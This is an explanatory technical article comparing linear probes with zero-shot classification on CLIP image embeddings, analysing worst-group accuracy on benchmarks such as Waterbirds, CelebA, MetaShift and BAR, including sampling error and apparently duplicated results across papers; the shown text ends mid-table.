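# Linear probes on CLIP embeddings and worst-group accuracy compared with zero-shot classification

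## CLIP, zero-shot classification, linear probes and worst-group accuracy

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a family of neural networks from OpenAI. The networks turn images and text into vectors of the same length, so that a photograph and a sentence describing it have similar vectors. Researchers use these vectors to classify images in two ways that need little computation and leave CLIP unchanged. In zero-shot classification, they write a short description of each class and assign each image to the description with the most similar vector, which requires no training on the task. In linear probing, they run labelled images through CLIP once and train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on the resulting vectors.

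Linear probes usually have higher average accuracy than zero-shot classification, meaning they classify a larger share of all images correctly. But a classifier can have a high average and still fail on nearly every image in a small group. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. A group might be waterbirds pictured against land, or blond men. In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) found that on some benchmarks a probe had higher average accuracy than zero-shot classification but lower worst-group accuracy. How to explain that finding, and how far to trust it, depends on what the two classifiers have in common and what worst-group accuracy measures.

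### How CLIP learns from image-text pairs

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with its accompanying text instead of the class label used in an ordinary image dataset. To make the dataset broad, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, drawn largely from the vocabulary of English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query.

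CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each a network that turns its input into a vector called an embedding. Radford and colleagues trained eight versions of the image encoder, using five ResNets (convolutional networks) and three Vision Transformers. Studies of worst-group accuracy often use the smallest ResNet, ResNet-50, and the largest Vision Transformer, ViT-L/14.

Training proceeds in batches of *N* pairs, with *N* = 32,768. The encoders embed all the images and all the texts in the batch and scale every embedding to length one. The dot product of an image embedding and a text embedding is then their cosine similarity, and a batch yields *N*² of these, of which only *N* belong to true pairs. The loss is low when each image is most similar to its own text among all the texts in the batch, and each text to its own image:

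$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right],\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{\hat{u}_i^{\top}\hat{v}_j}{\tau}$$

Here $\hat{u}_i$ is the normalised embedding of image *i*, $\hat{v}_j$ is the normalised embedding of text *j*, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number that sets how much small differences in similarity matter. CLIP learns $\tau$ along with its other parameters, starting from 0.07.

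This loss favours any feature that helps match a picture to its text. Some captions mention the gull, some the beach, and some both. We should therefore expect the embedding to carry information about both the bird and the background, and nothing in the training indicates which one matters.

### The zero-shot classifier

Zero-shot classification reuses the matching task. For each class one writes a prompt. The default of Radford and colleagues is "A photo of a {label}.", and for bird images Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, used "a type of bird, a photo of a {class}". The text encoder embeds the prompt for class *c* and scales it to length one, which gives $\hat{v}_c$. For an image with embedding *u*, the probability of class *c* is

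$$p(c\mid u)=\frac{\exp(\hat{v}_c^{\top}\hat{u}/\tau)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\hat{v}_{c'}^{\top}\hat{u}/\tau)},\qquad \hat{u}=\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

The right-hand side is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The classifier picks the class with the highest probability.

Zero-shot accuracy depends on the prompt, so a probe that scores "below zero-shot" scores below the classifier produced by a particular choice of prompt. On ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by putting the class name into the default sentence, and another 3.5 by averaging the embeddings of 80 prompts. Zhang and Ré tried several templates per dataset and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. They trained no weights for their zero-shot classifier, but they used labelled images, including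 group labels, to choose its prompt.

### The linear probe

A probe starts from the same image embeddings and ignores the text encoder. Its scores are

$$f(u)=W^{\top}u$$

where *W* is a matrix with one column of weights, $w_c$, for each class. Training picks the weights that minimise the average cross-entropy loss over *n* labelled images:

$$\hat{W}=\arg\min_{W}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log\frac{\exp(w_{y_i}^{\top}u_i)}{\sum_{c}\exp(w_{c}^{\top}u_i)}$$

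The encoder stays frozen. With CLIP's ResNet-50, an embedding has 1,024 entries, so a two-class probe learns 2,048 weights, compared with tens of millions in the full network. Many implementations add a constant per class (a bias) or a penalty on large weights. Every image counts equally in the average loss, so a group with few images has little effect on the result.

### Two linear classifiers on one embedding

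Zero-shot classification makes the same decisions as a linear probe whose columns are the prompt embeddings $\hat{v}_c$. For a given image, dividing by the length of *u* and by the temperature rescales all class scores by the same positive factor, so the highest-scoring class is the one with the largest $\hat{v}_c^{\top}u$. Radford and colleagues likewise describe the zero-shot layer as a logistic regression with normalised inputs, normalised weights and no bias, whose weights the text encoder generates.

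With two classes, each classifier uses a single direction in the embedding space, the difference between its two weight vectors. It classifies an image by which side of a flat boundary the image's embedding lies on. The direction comes from text in the zero-shot classifier and from labelled examples in the probe.

The zero-shot classifier is one of the settings of *W* that a probe could have ended up with. So if a probe does worse than zero-shot on some group, the embedding still contains the information needed to do better, but training led to different weights. Zhu and colleagues initialised their probes with the zero-shot weights, so any loss on a group relative to that starting point arose during training.

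Training a probe usually gives higher average accuracy than zero-shot classification. With all the training data available, Radford and colleagues found probes 10 to 25 points ahead on most of the datasets they tried. With little data, the advantage can disappear. Across 20 datasets, zero-shot classification matched the average performance of probes trained on four images per class. They attribute this to the fact that a prompt names the concept directly, while a probe has to infer it from a few labelled images. Because one photograph contains many visual concepts, many different rules can fit the same examples. They also tried adding a penalty that pulled a few-shot probe's weights towards the zero-shot ones, but the penalty selected by tuning was often so strong that the result was simply the zero-shot classifier.

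Their argument concerns small samples, but the ambiguity doesn't go away when a thousand images of waterbirds nearly all show water.

### Groups and the two accuracies

A spurious attribute is a property that correlates with the class in the training data without defining it, such as a water background for waterbirds. Write *y* for the class of an image and *a* for the value of its spurious attribute. A group *g* = (*y*, *a*) holds all images that share both, so two classes and two attribute values give four groups. The accuracy of a classifier *h* on a group with $n_g$ test images is

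$$\mathrm{acc}_g(h)=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Average accuracy weights the groups by their shares $\pi_g$ of the data, and worst-group accuracy takes the lowest of them:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{avg}}(h)=\sum_{g}\pi_g\,\mathrm{acc}_g(h),\qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{wg}}(h)=\min_{g}\,\mathrm{acc}_g(h)$$

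Zhang and Ré write the same quantities as errors, with a maximum instead of the minimum. An ordinary probe is trained with only the class labels, and the attribute is used to score its predictions.

Worst-group accuracy is the minimum across groups, computed separately for each classifier, so the worst group can differ between classifiers. The zero-shot classifier may be least accurate on landbirds on water, while the probe is least accurate on waterbirds on land. In that case, a lower worst-group accuracy for the probe doesn't mean that it is less accurate on every group, or even on the zero-shot classifier's worst group.

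### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) gave both of the main benchmarks their present form in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They built Waterbirds by cutting each bird along its outline from an existing dataset of bird photographs and pasting it onto a scene from an existing dataset of places. Water backgrounds show an ocean or lake, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, about 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

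CelebA contains about 200,000 portraits of celebrities. The task is to classify hair as blond or not blond, and the spurious attribute is gender, as recorded in the dataset's annotations. The correlation between hair color and gender occurs naturally in the data.

The training counts, as Zhu and colleagues list them, are these:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
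| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| CelebA | Women, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% |
| CelebA | Men, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Women, blond | 22,880 | 14.1% |
| CelebA | Men, blond | 1,387 | 0.85% |

The totals are 4,795 images for Waterbirds and 162,770 for CelebA. A second version of Waterbirds, reported in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026), has the same total but 12 fewer landbirds on land and 12 more waterbirds on water. The paper's CelebA counts match the table.

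In Waterbirds, the background alone gives the right class for 95% of the training images, but in CelebA, gender is a much poorer guide to hair colour. Although about 94% of the blond people are women, three quarters of the women aren't blond. A rule that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right only 55% of the time, while always answering "not blond" would be right 85% of the time.

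### What the average leaves out

In the Waterbirds validation and test sets, Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between the two backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise have had too few images to measure their accuracy. The group proportions in the test set therefore differ from those in the training set. To report an average that fits the training distribution, they compute each group's accuracy on the test images and weight the four results by the groups' shares of the *training* set, shown in the last column of the table.

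Reweighting can change the average a lot. A classifier that uses only the background, and so labels everything on water a waterbird, gets two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong. Its plain accuracy on the test images would be 50%, but its reweighted average is 95%. Waterbirds on land make up 11% of the test images but only 1.2% of the reweighted average. A classifier that has learned nothing about birds can therefore average in the mid-nineties on Waterbirds, and the reweighted averages in some papers aren't comparable with the plain averages in others.

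The same arithmetic applies to CelebA, a dataset that wasn't artificially constructed. Blond men are 1,387 of its 162,770 training images, or 0.85%. If a classifier mislabels 88% of them and images arrive in the training proportions, these errors lower average accuracy by 0.88 × 0.85, or about 0.75 percentage points. If the classifier made no other mistakes, its average accuracy would be 99.25% and its worst-group accuracy 12%. A 1.7-point improvement in accuracy on women who aren't blond would offset a 0.75-point loss in average accuracy.

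Real classifiers behave similarly. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA, starting from ImageNet weights rather than CLIP's, and measured 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% on the worst group, a gap that someone choosing between classifiers by average accuracy alone would miss.

### Sampling error

Worst-group accuracy has a weakness of its own, which is that it often rests on very few images. The Waterbirds test set has 5,794 images, 642 of them waterbirds on land, according to both Zhu and colleagues and *SwordBench* (2026). The smallest group in the CelebA test set, blond men, has 180. If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is *p*, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

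$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_g}}$$

The standard error is largest when *p* = 0.5, at 2.0 percentage points for 642 images and 3.7 for 180. At an accuracy of 10% or 90%, it falls to 1.2 points for 642 images and 2.2 for 180. Sagawa and colleagues reported errors of 1.9 points for a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% on Waterbirds and 3.7 points for one of 47.8% on CelebA. These match the formula's results for 642 and 180 images, which supports those group sizes.

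Comparing two classifiers involves two such errors. If they were independent, the standard error of the difference would be up to 2.8 points on Waterbirds and 5.3 on CelebA, so a gap would have to reach roughly 5 points on Waterbirds or 10 on CelebA to be distinguishable from chance. The actual standard error is usually smaller because two classifiers tested on the same photographs tend to fail on the same ones, but calculating it requires both classifiers' predictions for each image. Measured worst-group accuracy is also biased slightly downward, because when several groups have similar true accuracies, the lowest measured one is likely to come from a group whose test sample happened to be harder than usual.

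Tuning adds a different kind of noise because the validation groups are also small. *SwordBench* reports 133 waterbirds on land in the validation set of the standard version of Waterbirds, and Holstege and colleagues report 182 blond men in CelebA's. Zhu and colleagues trained for 100 passes over the data, checked worst-group accuracy on the validation set after each pass, and kept the best checkpoint. On Waterbirds, each check can have a standard error of about 4 points, so the choice of checkpoint depends partly on chance. None of these figures includes the variation between training runs, which only repeated runs can measure.

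## The published comparisons, benchmark by benchmark

Zhang and Ré found that a linear probe can do worse than zero-shot classification on the worst group when they studied how evenly large pretrained models perform across groups. They tested zero-shot classification with 11 models on nine benchmarks. Seven of the models are CLIP encoders, two come from CLOOB, a relative of CLIP with a different training loss, and two are GPT-Neo language models, used for the text benchmarks. They reported linear probes for fewer models: CLIP's ResNet-50 on all seven image benchmarks, CLIP's ViT-L/14 on four of those, and the larger GPT-Neo on the two text benchmarks. This gives 13 comparisons between a probe and zero-shot classification, 11 of them with CLIP.

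They also trained an adapter, a small network with one hidden layer that transforms the image embedding before it is compared with the class prompts as usual. The probe and the adapter both start from the same frozen embeddings and minimise average training loss on the same class labels. They then proposed a contrastive adapter, which adds a loss that pulls together distant embeddings of the same class. Its worst-group accuracy was higher than that of zero-shot classification on all nine benchmarks.

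### Eight comparisons on CLIP embeddings

For their main results, Zhang and Ré ran both CLIP encoders on four benchmarks. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the groups depend on a spurious attribute. BREEDS Living-17 has 17 broad animal categories as its classes, and its groups are subclasses, so gibbons and gorillas are separate groups within the ape class. CIFAR-10.02 merges CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with CIFAR-10.2, a later set with the same classes, and each class has one group per source.

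Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent. The last column gives the change in worst-group accuracy from zero-shot to probe, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Encoder | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Adapter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 36.6 / 92.2 | 7.9 / 93.5 | 60.8 / 96.0 | −28.7 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 25.7 / 87.3 | 65.9 / 97.6 | 78.4 / 97.8 | +40.2 |
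| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 74.0 / 81.9 | 11.9 / 94.7 | 36.1 / 94.2 | −62.1 |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 62.1 / 71.9 | 28.3 / 94.7 | 36.7 / 94.2 | −33.8 |
| Living-17 | ResNet-50 | 6.0 / 86.7 | 53.3 / 90.8 | 70.7 / 94.0 | +47.3 |
| Living-17 | ViT-L/14 | 4.0 / 86.6 | 84.0 / 98.6 | 82.7 / 98.2 | +80.0 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | ResNet-50 | 39.1 / 69.9 | 51.3 / 77.7 | 68.8 / 86.0 | +12.2 |
| CIFAR-10.02 | ViT-L/14 | 72.0 / 93.2 | 87.5 / 96.1 | 87.0 / 96.9 | +15.5 |

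The probe has higher average accuracy than zero-shot classification in all eight rows. Its worst-group accuracy is lower in three rows (Waterbirds with ResNet-50 and CelebA with both encoders) and higher in the other five. The probe loses 62.1 points on CelebA, more than the 37.9 points that the paper's introduction gives as the largest loss. The 37.9-point figure is the adapter's loss on the same dataset.

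The three drops are too large to be due to chance. With ResNet-50, the standard deviation of the probe's worst-group accuracy across three training runs was at most 1.0 point on these benchmarks. Each drop is also more than six times its standard error, as estimated from the size of the smallest test group, even assuming the two classifiers' errors are independent.

The size of the Waterbirds drop is uncertain because the same paper gives two sets of zero-shot results for ResNet-50. The appendix lists a worst-group accuracy of 49.8% and an average of 91.0%, rather than 36.6% and 92.2%. The appendix figures also appear in the row for WiSE-FT, a method that takes a weighted average of the zero-shot weights and the probe's weights. Zhang and Ré tried mixes in steps of a tenth, and on Waterbirds no mix beat pure zero-shot classification, so the WiSE-FT row is presumably the zero-shot classifier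 itself. Measured from 49.8%, the drop to 7.9% is 41.9 points instead of 28.7.

On CelebA, the same mixing did better than either component alone, and the selected mix reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% with ResNet-50 and 80.0% with ViT-L/14. A mix can beat both components if they fail on different groups, because moving from one component toward the other then raises accuracy on one group before it sharply lowers accuracy on another.

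The adapter reached 60.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with ResNet-50, using the same embeddings and training images as the probe. The scarcity of waterbirds on land therefore can't by itself explain the probe's 7.9%. The adapter has a hidden layer and keeps the text prompts as its class weights, and either difference might have helped it. But on CelebA the adapter, like the probe, fell well below zero-shot classification.

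### Group labels in both baselines

Zhang and Ré trained their classifiers without group labels, but both baselines used group labels for the validation images. They chose the probe's training settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on those images, which was also used to choose the zero-shot prompt. Worst-group accuracy can't be computed from class labels alone. For example, computing the accuracy on waterbirds on land requires knowing which validation waterbirds are on land.

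As a result, the zero-shot scores are probably better than a user without group labels would get from the default prompt, which makes them harder for the probe to beat. But the probe was also selected using group labels. Its 7.9% on Waterbirds comes from the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the worst validation group, rather than the best average accuracy. Early stopping can only choose among the classifiers that training produces, so how much this selection can help depends on the optimiser settings.

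Selecting the best candidate should favour the probe over zero-shot classification, if it favours either. Training a probe for up to 100 epochs under several settings produces hundreds of candidates, while the prompts provide only a few fixed classifiers.

### The remaining five benchmarks

The appendix has results for three more image benchmarks, all with ResNet-50, and for the two text benchmarks with GPT-Neo. BREEDS Nonliving-26 is the counterpart of Living-17 for 26 categories of objects. CIFAR-10.001 merges CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1, another re-collected dataset. FMoW has satellite images in 62 building and land-use categories, with continental regions as groups. The task in Amazon is to predict whether a product review is positive, with product categories as groups. The task in CivilComments is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, with groups based on the demographic identities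 it mentions.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Adapter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonliving-26 | 6.0 / 72.3 | 32.0 / 82.3 | 61.3 / 92.1 | +26.0 |
| CIFAR-10.001 | 31.4 / 69.8 | 44.0 / 75.2 | 68.2 / 87.3 | +12.6 |
| FMoW | 10.5 / 13.2 | 21.6 / 24.1 | 41.3 / 43.6 | +11.1 |
| Amazon (text) | 79.4 / 86.7 | 87.2 / 93.3 | 87.2 / 93.6 | +7.8 |
| CivilComments (text) | 16.0 / 74.8 | 46.7 / 51.2 | 32.1 / 37.7 | +30.7 |

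The probe improves on zero-shot worst-group accuracy in all five, so with one encoder per benchmark, it falls below zero-shot only on Waterbirds and CelebA. The CivilComments gain is weak evidence for the probe, whose average accuracy there drops to 51.2% on a two-class task. Random guessing would score about 50% on every group, so it would almost always beat the zero-shot classifier's worst-group accuracy of 16.0%.

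Some of the larger gains are also due in large part to a weak zero-shot classifier. On Living-17 with ViT-L/14, zero-shot classification gets 86.6% of all images right but only 4.0% of those in the worst subclass. This suggests that the name of the broad category fits one of its subclasses badly. Zhang and Ré also tried prompts that included the group, which for this benchmark means the subclass. Worst-group accuracy rose from 4.0% to 48.0% with ViT-L/14 and from 6.0% to 30.0% with ResNet-50. On Nonliving-26 it rose from 6.0% to 56.0%, above the probe's 32.0%. The encoder could therefore already recognise many of these images when given a better description, and the probe's labelled examples compensated for a poor description.

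Zhu and colleagues report higher zero-shot scores on Living-17 than Zhang and Ré do, at 38.0% with ResNet-50 and 48.0% with ViT-L/14. Prompt wording may explain part of the difference, but the groups may also differ. Zhu and colleagues list a majority and a minority group for each class, with 100 test images in each. Zhang and Ré's zero-shot scores are all multiples of 2%, which is consistent with groups of 50. A group of 100 that pools two subclasses can have a moderate score even if accuracy on one of them is very low. The probe's scores of 53.3% and 84.0% exceed the zero-shot scores in both papers.

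### One measurement printed twice

Zhu and colleagues report the same linear-probe results on Waterbirds and CelebA as Zhang and Ré, so their paper may not be an independent confirmation. The probe's worst-group accuracy on the two benchmarks is 7.9% and 11.9% with ResNet-50, and 65.9% and 28.3% with ViT-L/14. These four figures and the corresponding average accuracies match to the decimal, and the probe's four figures for Living-17 match as well.

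Their supplement doesn't mention taking results from earlier work, and it describes the optimiser, learning rate and number of epochs "for all methods evaluated in our experiments", which suggests new runs. But the rows for WiSE-FT and the contrastive adapter also match the 2022 figures on Waterbirds and CelebA, for both encoders. On Living-17, a row labelled JTT has the same four numbers that Zhang and Ré reported for a different method. JTT retrains on the images a previous model got wrong, whereas the other method retrains the last layer on upsampled data. Independent runs wouldn't produce such matches, especially across two different methods.

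The described procedure also makes the match implausible. The probes start at the zero-shot weights and train with a very low learning rate, so at least one of the candidate checkpoints should have been close to zero-shot classification, unless the first pass over the data moved the weights a long way. A selected probe with 7.9% would be strange when the paper's zero-shot classifier has 54.2%.

The two papers therefore provide only one measurement of the probe on Waterbirds and CelebA for each main encoder. But their zero-shot scores differ, and on CelebA with ViT-L/14 the difference is large enough to remove the drop in worst-group accuracy from zero-shot to the probe.

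### MetaShift and BAR

Zhu and colleagues add two benchmarks to those in the earlier paper. One is MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs and the spurious attribute is indoor or outdoor surroundings. The training set has 630 indoor cats, 153 outdoor cats, 402 indoor dogs and 635 outdoor dogs. The two classes are similar in size, and guessing from the surroundings alone would be right for about 70% of the images, compared with 95% on Waterbirds.

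On this benchmark, the probe lowers worst-group accuracy without the usual measurable gain in average accuracy. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy falls from 86.2% for zero-shot classification to 75.4% for the probe, and average accuracy falls from 95.4% to 94.4%. With ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy falls from 93.2% to 84.6%, while average accuracy rises from 96.2% to 96.7%. One percentage point is about nine of the 874 test images, so neither change in the average is distinguishable from chance.

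The drop in worst-group accuracy is measured on few photographs, since the test set has only 65 outdoor cats. A score of 86.2% matches 56 correct out of 65, and no score in the other three groups could round to it, so outdoor cats must be the worst group for zero-shot classification with ResNet-50. If they are also the probe's worst group, its 75.4% means 49 correct, and the 10.8-point drop is a difference of seven cats. Treating the two sets of errors as independent gives a standard error of about 6.8 points for the difference, so the drop is only 1.6 standard errors. The ViT-L/14 result is no more certain. It is in the same direction, but both encoders were tested on the same images, so it adds less evidence than a fresh sample would.

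The selection procedure also casts doubt on the MetaShift result. A probe that starts from the zero-shot weights and is selected by worst-group accuracy on validation images should not normally finish 11 points below its start. A small, noisy validation set could explain this, as could a baseline trained differently from the description. The result is suggestive evidence of a drop, but weaker than the 11-point gap implies.

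BAR is a set of photographs of six actions, each with a typical location. Climbing usually takes place on a rock wall, fishing on a water surface and throwing on a playing field. The original test set shows the same actions in other locations. Zhu and colleagues moved 5% of those test images into the training set, which then had 1,761 typical images and 36 unusual ones. They tested only on the unusual ones, so there is no average accuracy to compare with worst-group accuracy. BAR has no validation set, and they used the final checkpoint.

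On this benchmark, the probe lowers worst-group accuracy from 74.4% to 54.9% with ResNet-50 but raises it from 81.7% to 89.0% with ViT-L/14. Both ResNet-50 scores match only one of the six test groups, the 82 unusual throwing photographs, of which zero-shot classification got 61 right and the probe 45. Throwing is the smallest class in the training set and has only three unusual examples. Zhu and colleagues illustrate its unusual setting with a water surface, which is the typical setting for fishing, so a probe that had learned to associate water with fishing would misclassify these images.

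The ResNet-50 drop is about 2.7 standard errors if the two sets of errors are independent. The ViT-L/14 gain is about 1.3 standard errors, or six photographs if throwing is again the worst group. BAR is therefore reasonable evidence that a probe can lower worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50, but it is too weak to show whether a probe helps with ViT-L/14 or merely does no harm.

### Newer encoders

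The image comparisons so far all use OpenAI's original CLIP encoders. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) tested three newer encoders. Two are CLIP models trained on LAION, a public collection of image-text pairs: a Vision Transformer (ViT-B/16) and a convolutional network (ConvNeXt-W). The third is SigLIP 2, whose training loss scores each image-text pair separately instead of ranking the texts in a batch against each other. Zaazou and Thomas wanted a pre-training method that makes embeddings less sensitive to backgrounds, and they used the plain zero-shot classifier and probe as baselines.

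The comparison uses Waterbirds at two strengths of correlation. At 95%, the training set includes some birds on the opposite background, as in the standard version. At 100%, every training and validation bird is on the matching background. The comparison also includes a gender classification task, made by cutting people out of photographs from COCO, a large image dataset, and pasting them onto stereotyped scenes, with women in kitchens and men on construction sites. The test sets contain all four groups in equal numbers.

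| Benchmark | Encoder | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 95% | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 51.3 / 74.5 | 61.6 / 79.8 | +10.3 |
| Waterbirds, 95% | CLIP ConvNeXt-W | 47.2 / 75.3 | 57.1 / 81.5 | +9.9 |
| Waterbirds, 95% | SigLIP 2 | 50.9 / 72.4 | 67.4 / 83.6 | +16.5 |
| Waterbirds, 100% | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 51.3 / 74.5 | 24.5 / 62.4 | −26.8 |
| Waterbirds, 100% | CLIP ConvNeXt-W | 47.2 / 75.3 | 31.3 / 63.3 | −15.9 |
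| Waterbirds, 100% | SigLIP 2 | 50.9 / 72.4 | 21.9 / 63.2 | −29.0 |
| COCO gender, 95% | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.3 / 71.4 | 23.4 / 57.3 | −24.9 |
| COCO gender, 95% | SigLIP 2 | 64.2 / 71.3 | 32.3 / 58.9 | −31.9 |
| COCO gender, 100% | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 48.3 / 71.4 | 5.3 / 49.6 | −43.0 |
| COCO gender, 100% | SigLIP 2 | 64.2 / 71.3 | 9.3 / 51.4 | −54.9 |

On Waterbirds at 95%, the probe beats zero-shot classification on the worst group with all three encoders. But on the gender task, also at 95%, the probe loses 25 points with CLIP and 32 with SigLIP 2, so newer encoders don't fully remove the problem. Its averages of 57.3% and 58.9% are not far above the 50% that a classifier would get on this test set using only the background.

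The averages here fall with the worst group because each group counts for a quarter of the test set. They are therefore not comparable with Zhang and Ré's averages, which give typical images more weight.

The two Waterbirds versions make the most controlled comparison in this literature. They use the same encoder, test set and zero-shot classifier, and differ only in their training and validation data. When a small share of training birds appear on the opposite background, the probe's worst-group accuracy is 10 to 17 points above that of zero-shot classification. When none do (the 100% version), it is 16 to 29 points below. Some drop is expected in that version, because a rule based on the background fits the training labels as well as one based on the bird. The probe therefore has no reason in the data to prefer the bird, whereas the zero-shot classifier has a prompt that names it.

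The choice of pre-training data seems to matter little under those conditions. Zaazou and Thomas ran the 100% version with CLIP ViT-B/16 models trained on four different datasets, including OpenAI's original one, and the probe's worst-group accuracy ranged from 19.6% to 22.3%. The 19.6% for LAION is about five points below the 24.5% in their main results for what appears to be the same configuration, which suggests how much these figures can vary between experiments.

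Zaazou and Thomas produced the labels for the gender task automatically, using a procedure that included zero-shot classification. These labels may agree with a zero-shot classifier more often than human labels would, which would inflate its score. This would exaggerate how far the probe falls behind zero-shot classification, but it could hardly explain why the probe's worst-group accuracy is as low as 23.4%.

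CelebA lacks a similar test with newer encoders, although zero-shot results exist. In *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, Zawish and Davy (2026) measured zero-shot worst-group accuracy of 79.6% on CelebA and 50.8% on Waterbirds, using a LAION-trained ViT-L/14 from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. A plain probe on that encoder would need at least 79.6% on CelebA to avoid a drop, far more than the 28.3% that Zhang and Ré measured for a probe on OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

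### Where the probe helps and where it hurts

Zhang and Ré observed that probes helped when the training groups were balanced and could hurt when some groups were rare. But in their own results the probe also gains 12 to 16 points on CIFAR-10.02, where the largest group has 4,039 training images and the smallest 431. Living-17, the benchmark with the largest gains, may be another exception. Zhang and Ré describe it as balanced, with groups of 1,009 to 1,076 images, but they also write that they added only 5% of the images from the subclasses originally reserved for testing, which make up half of the benchmark's design. Zhu and colleagues list 2,340 majority and 117 minority images per class, a ratio of 20 to 1. If that count describes the data behind the published probe, Living-17 is also heavily imbalanced.

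A better way to divide the benchmarks is by whether the attribute that defines the groups can mislead a classifier about the class. On Waterbirds, a water background occurs in both classes but makes one much more likely. The same is true of gender on CelebA, surroundings on MetaShift, location on BAR and scenery in the COCO task. On Living-17 and Nonliving-26, each subclass belongs to only one class, so learning to recognise gorillas can only help with apes, however few gorillas there are. On the CIFAR benchmarks, every class draws on both sources, so the source reveals little about the class. FMoW and Amazon are less clear. Region or product type may well be informative about the class, but each group pools all the classes and so doesn't isolate the cases where such a cue fails.

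Every drop in worst-group accuracy reported here, including all three in the main results of Zhang and Ré, occurs on a benchmark with a misleading attribute. The image benchmarks without one show only gains. The probe therefore seems to hurt a rare group mainly when the group's attribute points to the wrong class. A misleading attribute doesn't always lead to a drop, however, since the probe often improves worst-group accuracy on those benchmarks too.

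The zero-shot score explains part of the remaining differences. Zero-shot classification gets only 4% to 6% of the worst group right on Living-17, so a probe can't lower that score much, but it gets 86% to 93% right on MetaShift, where a probe can lower it a lot. Yet the probe raises worst-group accuracy on CIFAR-10.02, where the zero-shot score is 72.0%, and lowers it on Waterbirds, where the score is 36.6%. Correlation strength doesn't fully explain the differences either, because at 95% correlation, probing the newer encoders raises accuracy on Waterbirds and lowers it on the gender task.

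On two benchmarks, Waterbirds and BAR, the encoder also affects whether the probe beats zero-shot classification. On both, the probe does worse than zero-shot classification with ResNet-50 and better with ViT-L/14. ResNet-50 is the only encoder with which the probe does worse on Waterbirds. At the standard 95% correlation, the probe beats zero-shot classification with ViT-L/14, the three newer encoders, and three other CLIP encoders that Zhu and colleagues tested, including the slightly larger ResNet-101.

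## Waterbirds: why one probe scored 7.9% and others above 56%

Five papers report a total of eleven plain probes on the standard (95%) version of Waterbirds. Ten of them have worst-group accuracies between 56.8% and 72.3%, and each beats the zero-shot classifier in its own paper. The other, Zhang and Ré's ResNet-50 probe, scores 7.9% and is the only one that does worse than zero-shot classification. One of the ten higher-scoring probes also uses ResNet-50.

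### Ten other probes

The second ResNet-50 probe comes from *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, in which Dai and Joshi (2024) tested whether a linear classifier could pick out the bird in CLIP's embedding better than a text prompt can. They froze the encoders and trained a linear layer on the class labels for one pass over the training images. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 61.4% for the probe and 36.1% for zero-shot classification. With ViT-L/14@336px, a version of ViT-L/14 that takes larger images, it was 72.3% for the probe and 35.7% for zero-shot classification.

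In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) used CLIP mainly to guide another network's attention within an image. As baselines, they ran zero-shot CLIP, which reached 43.5% worst-group accuracy, and a logistic regression on CLIP's image features, which reached 56.9%. The regression followed the procedure of Radford and colleagues, who fitted their probes with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses estimates of the loss's curvature and usually gets close to the minimum on a problem of this size. The attention maps came from CLIP's ResNet-50. If the regression used that encoder too, its result is a second direct contradiction of the 7.9%.

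Zhu and colleagues trained probes on three more CLIP encoders with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Their zero-shot figures for these encoders match those of Zhang and Ré to the decimal. Zhang and Ré report no probe results for these encoders, so at least the probe figures did not come from their paper.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The other three of the eleven are Zaazou and Thomas's probes on newer encoders, which scored 57% to 67%.

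| Study | Encoder | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ré | ResNet-50 | 36.6 | 7.9 | −28.7 |
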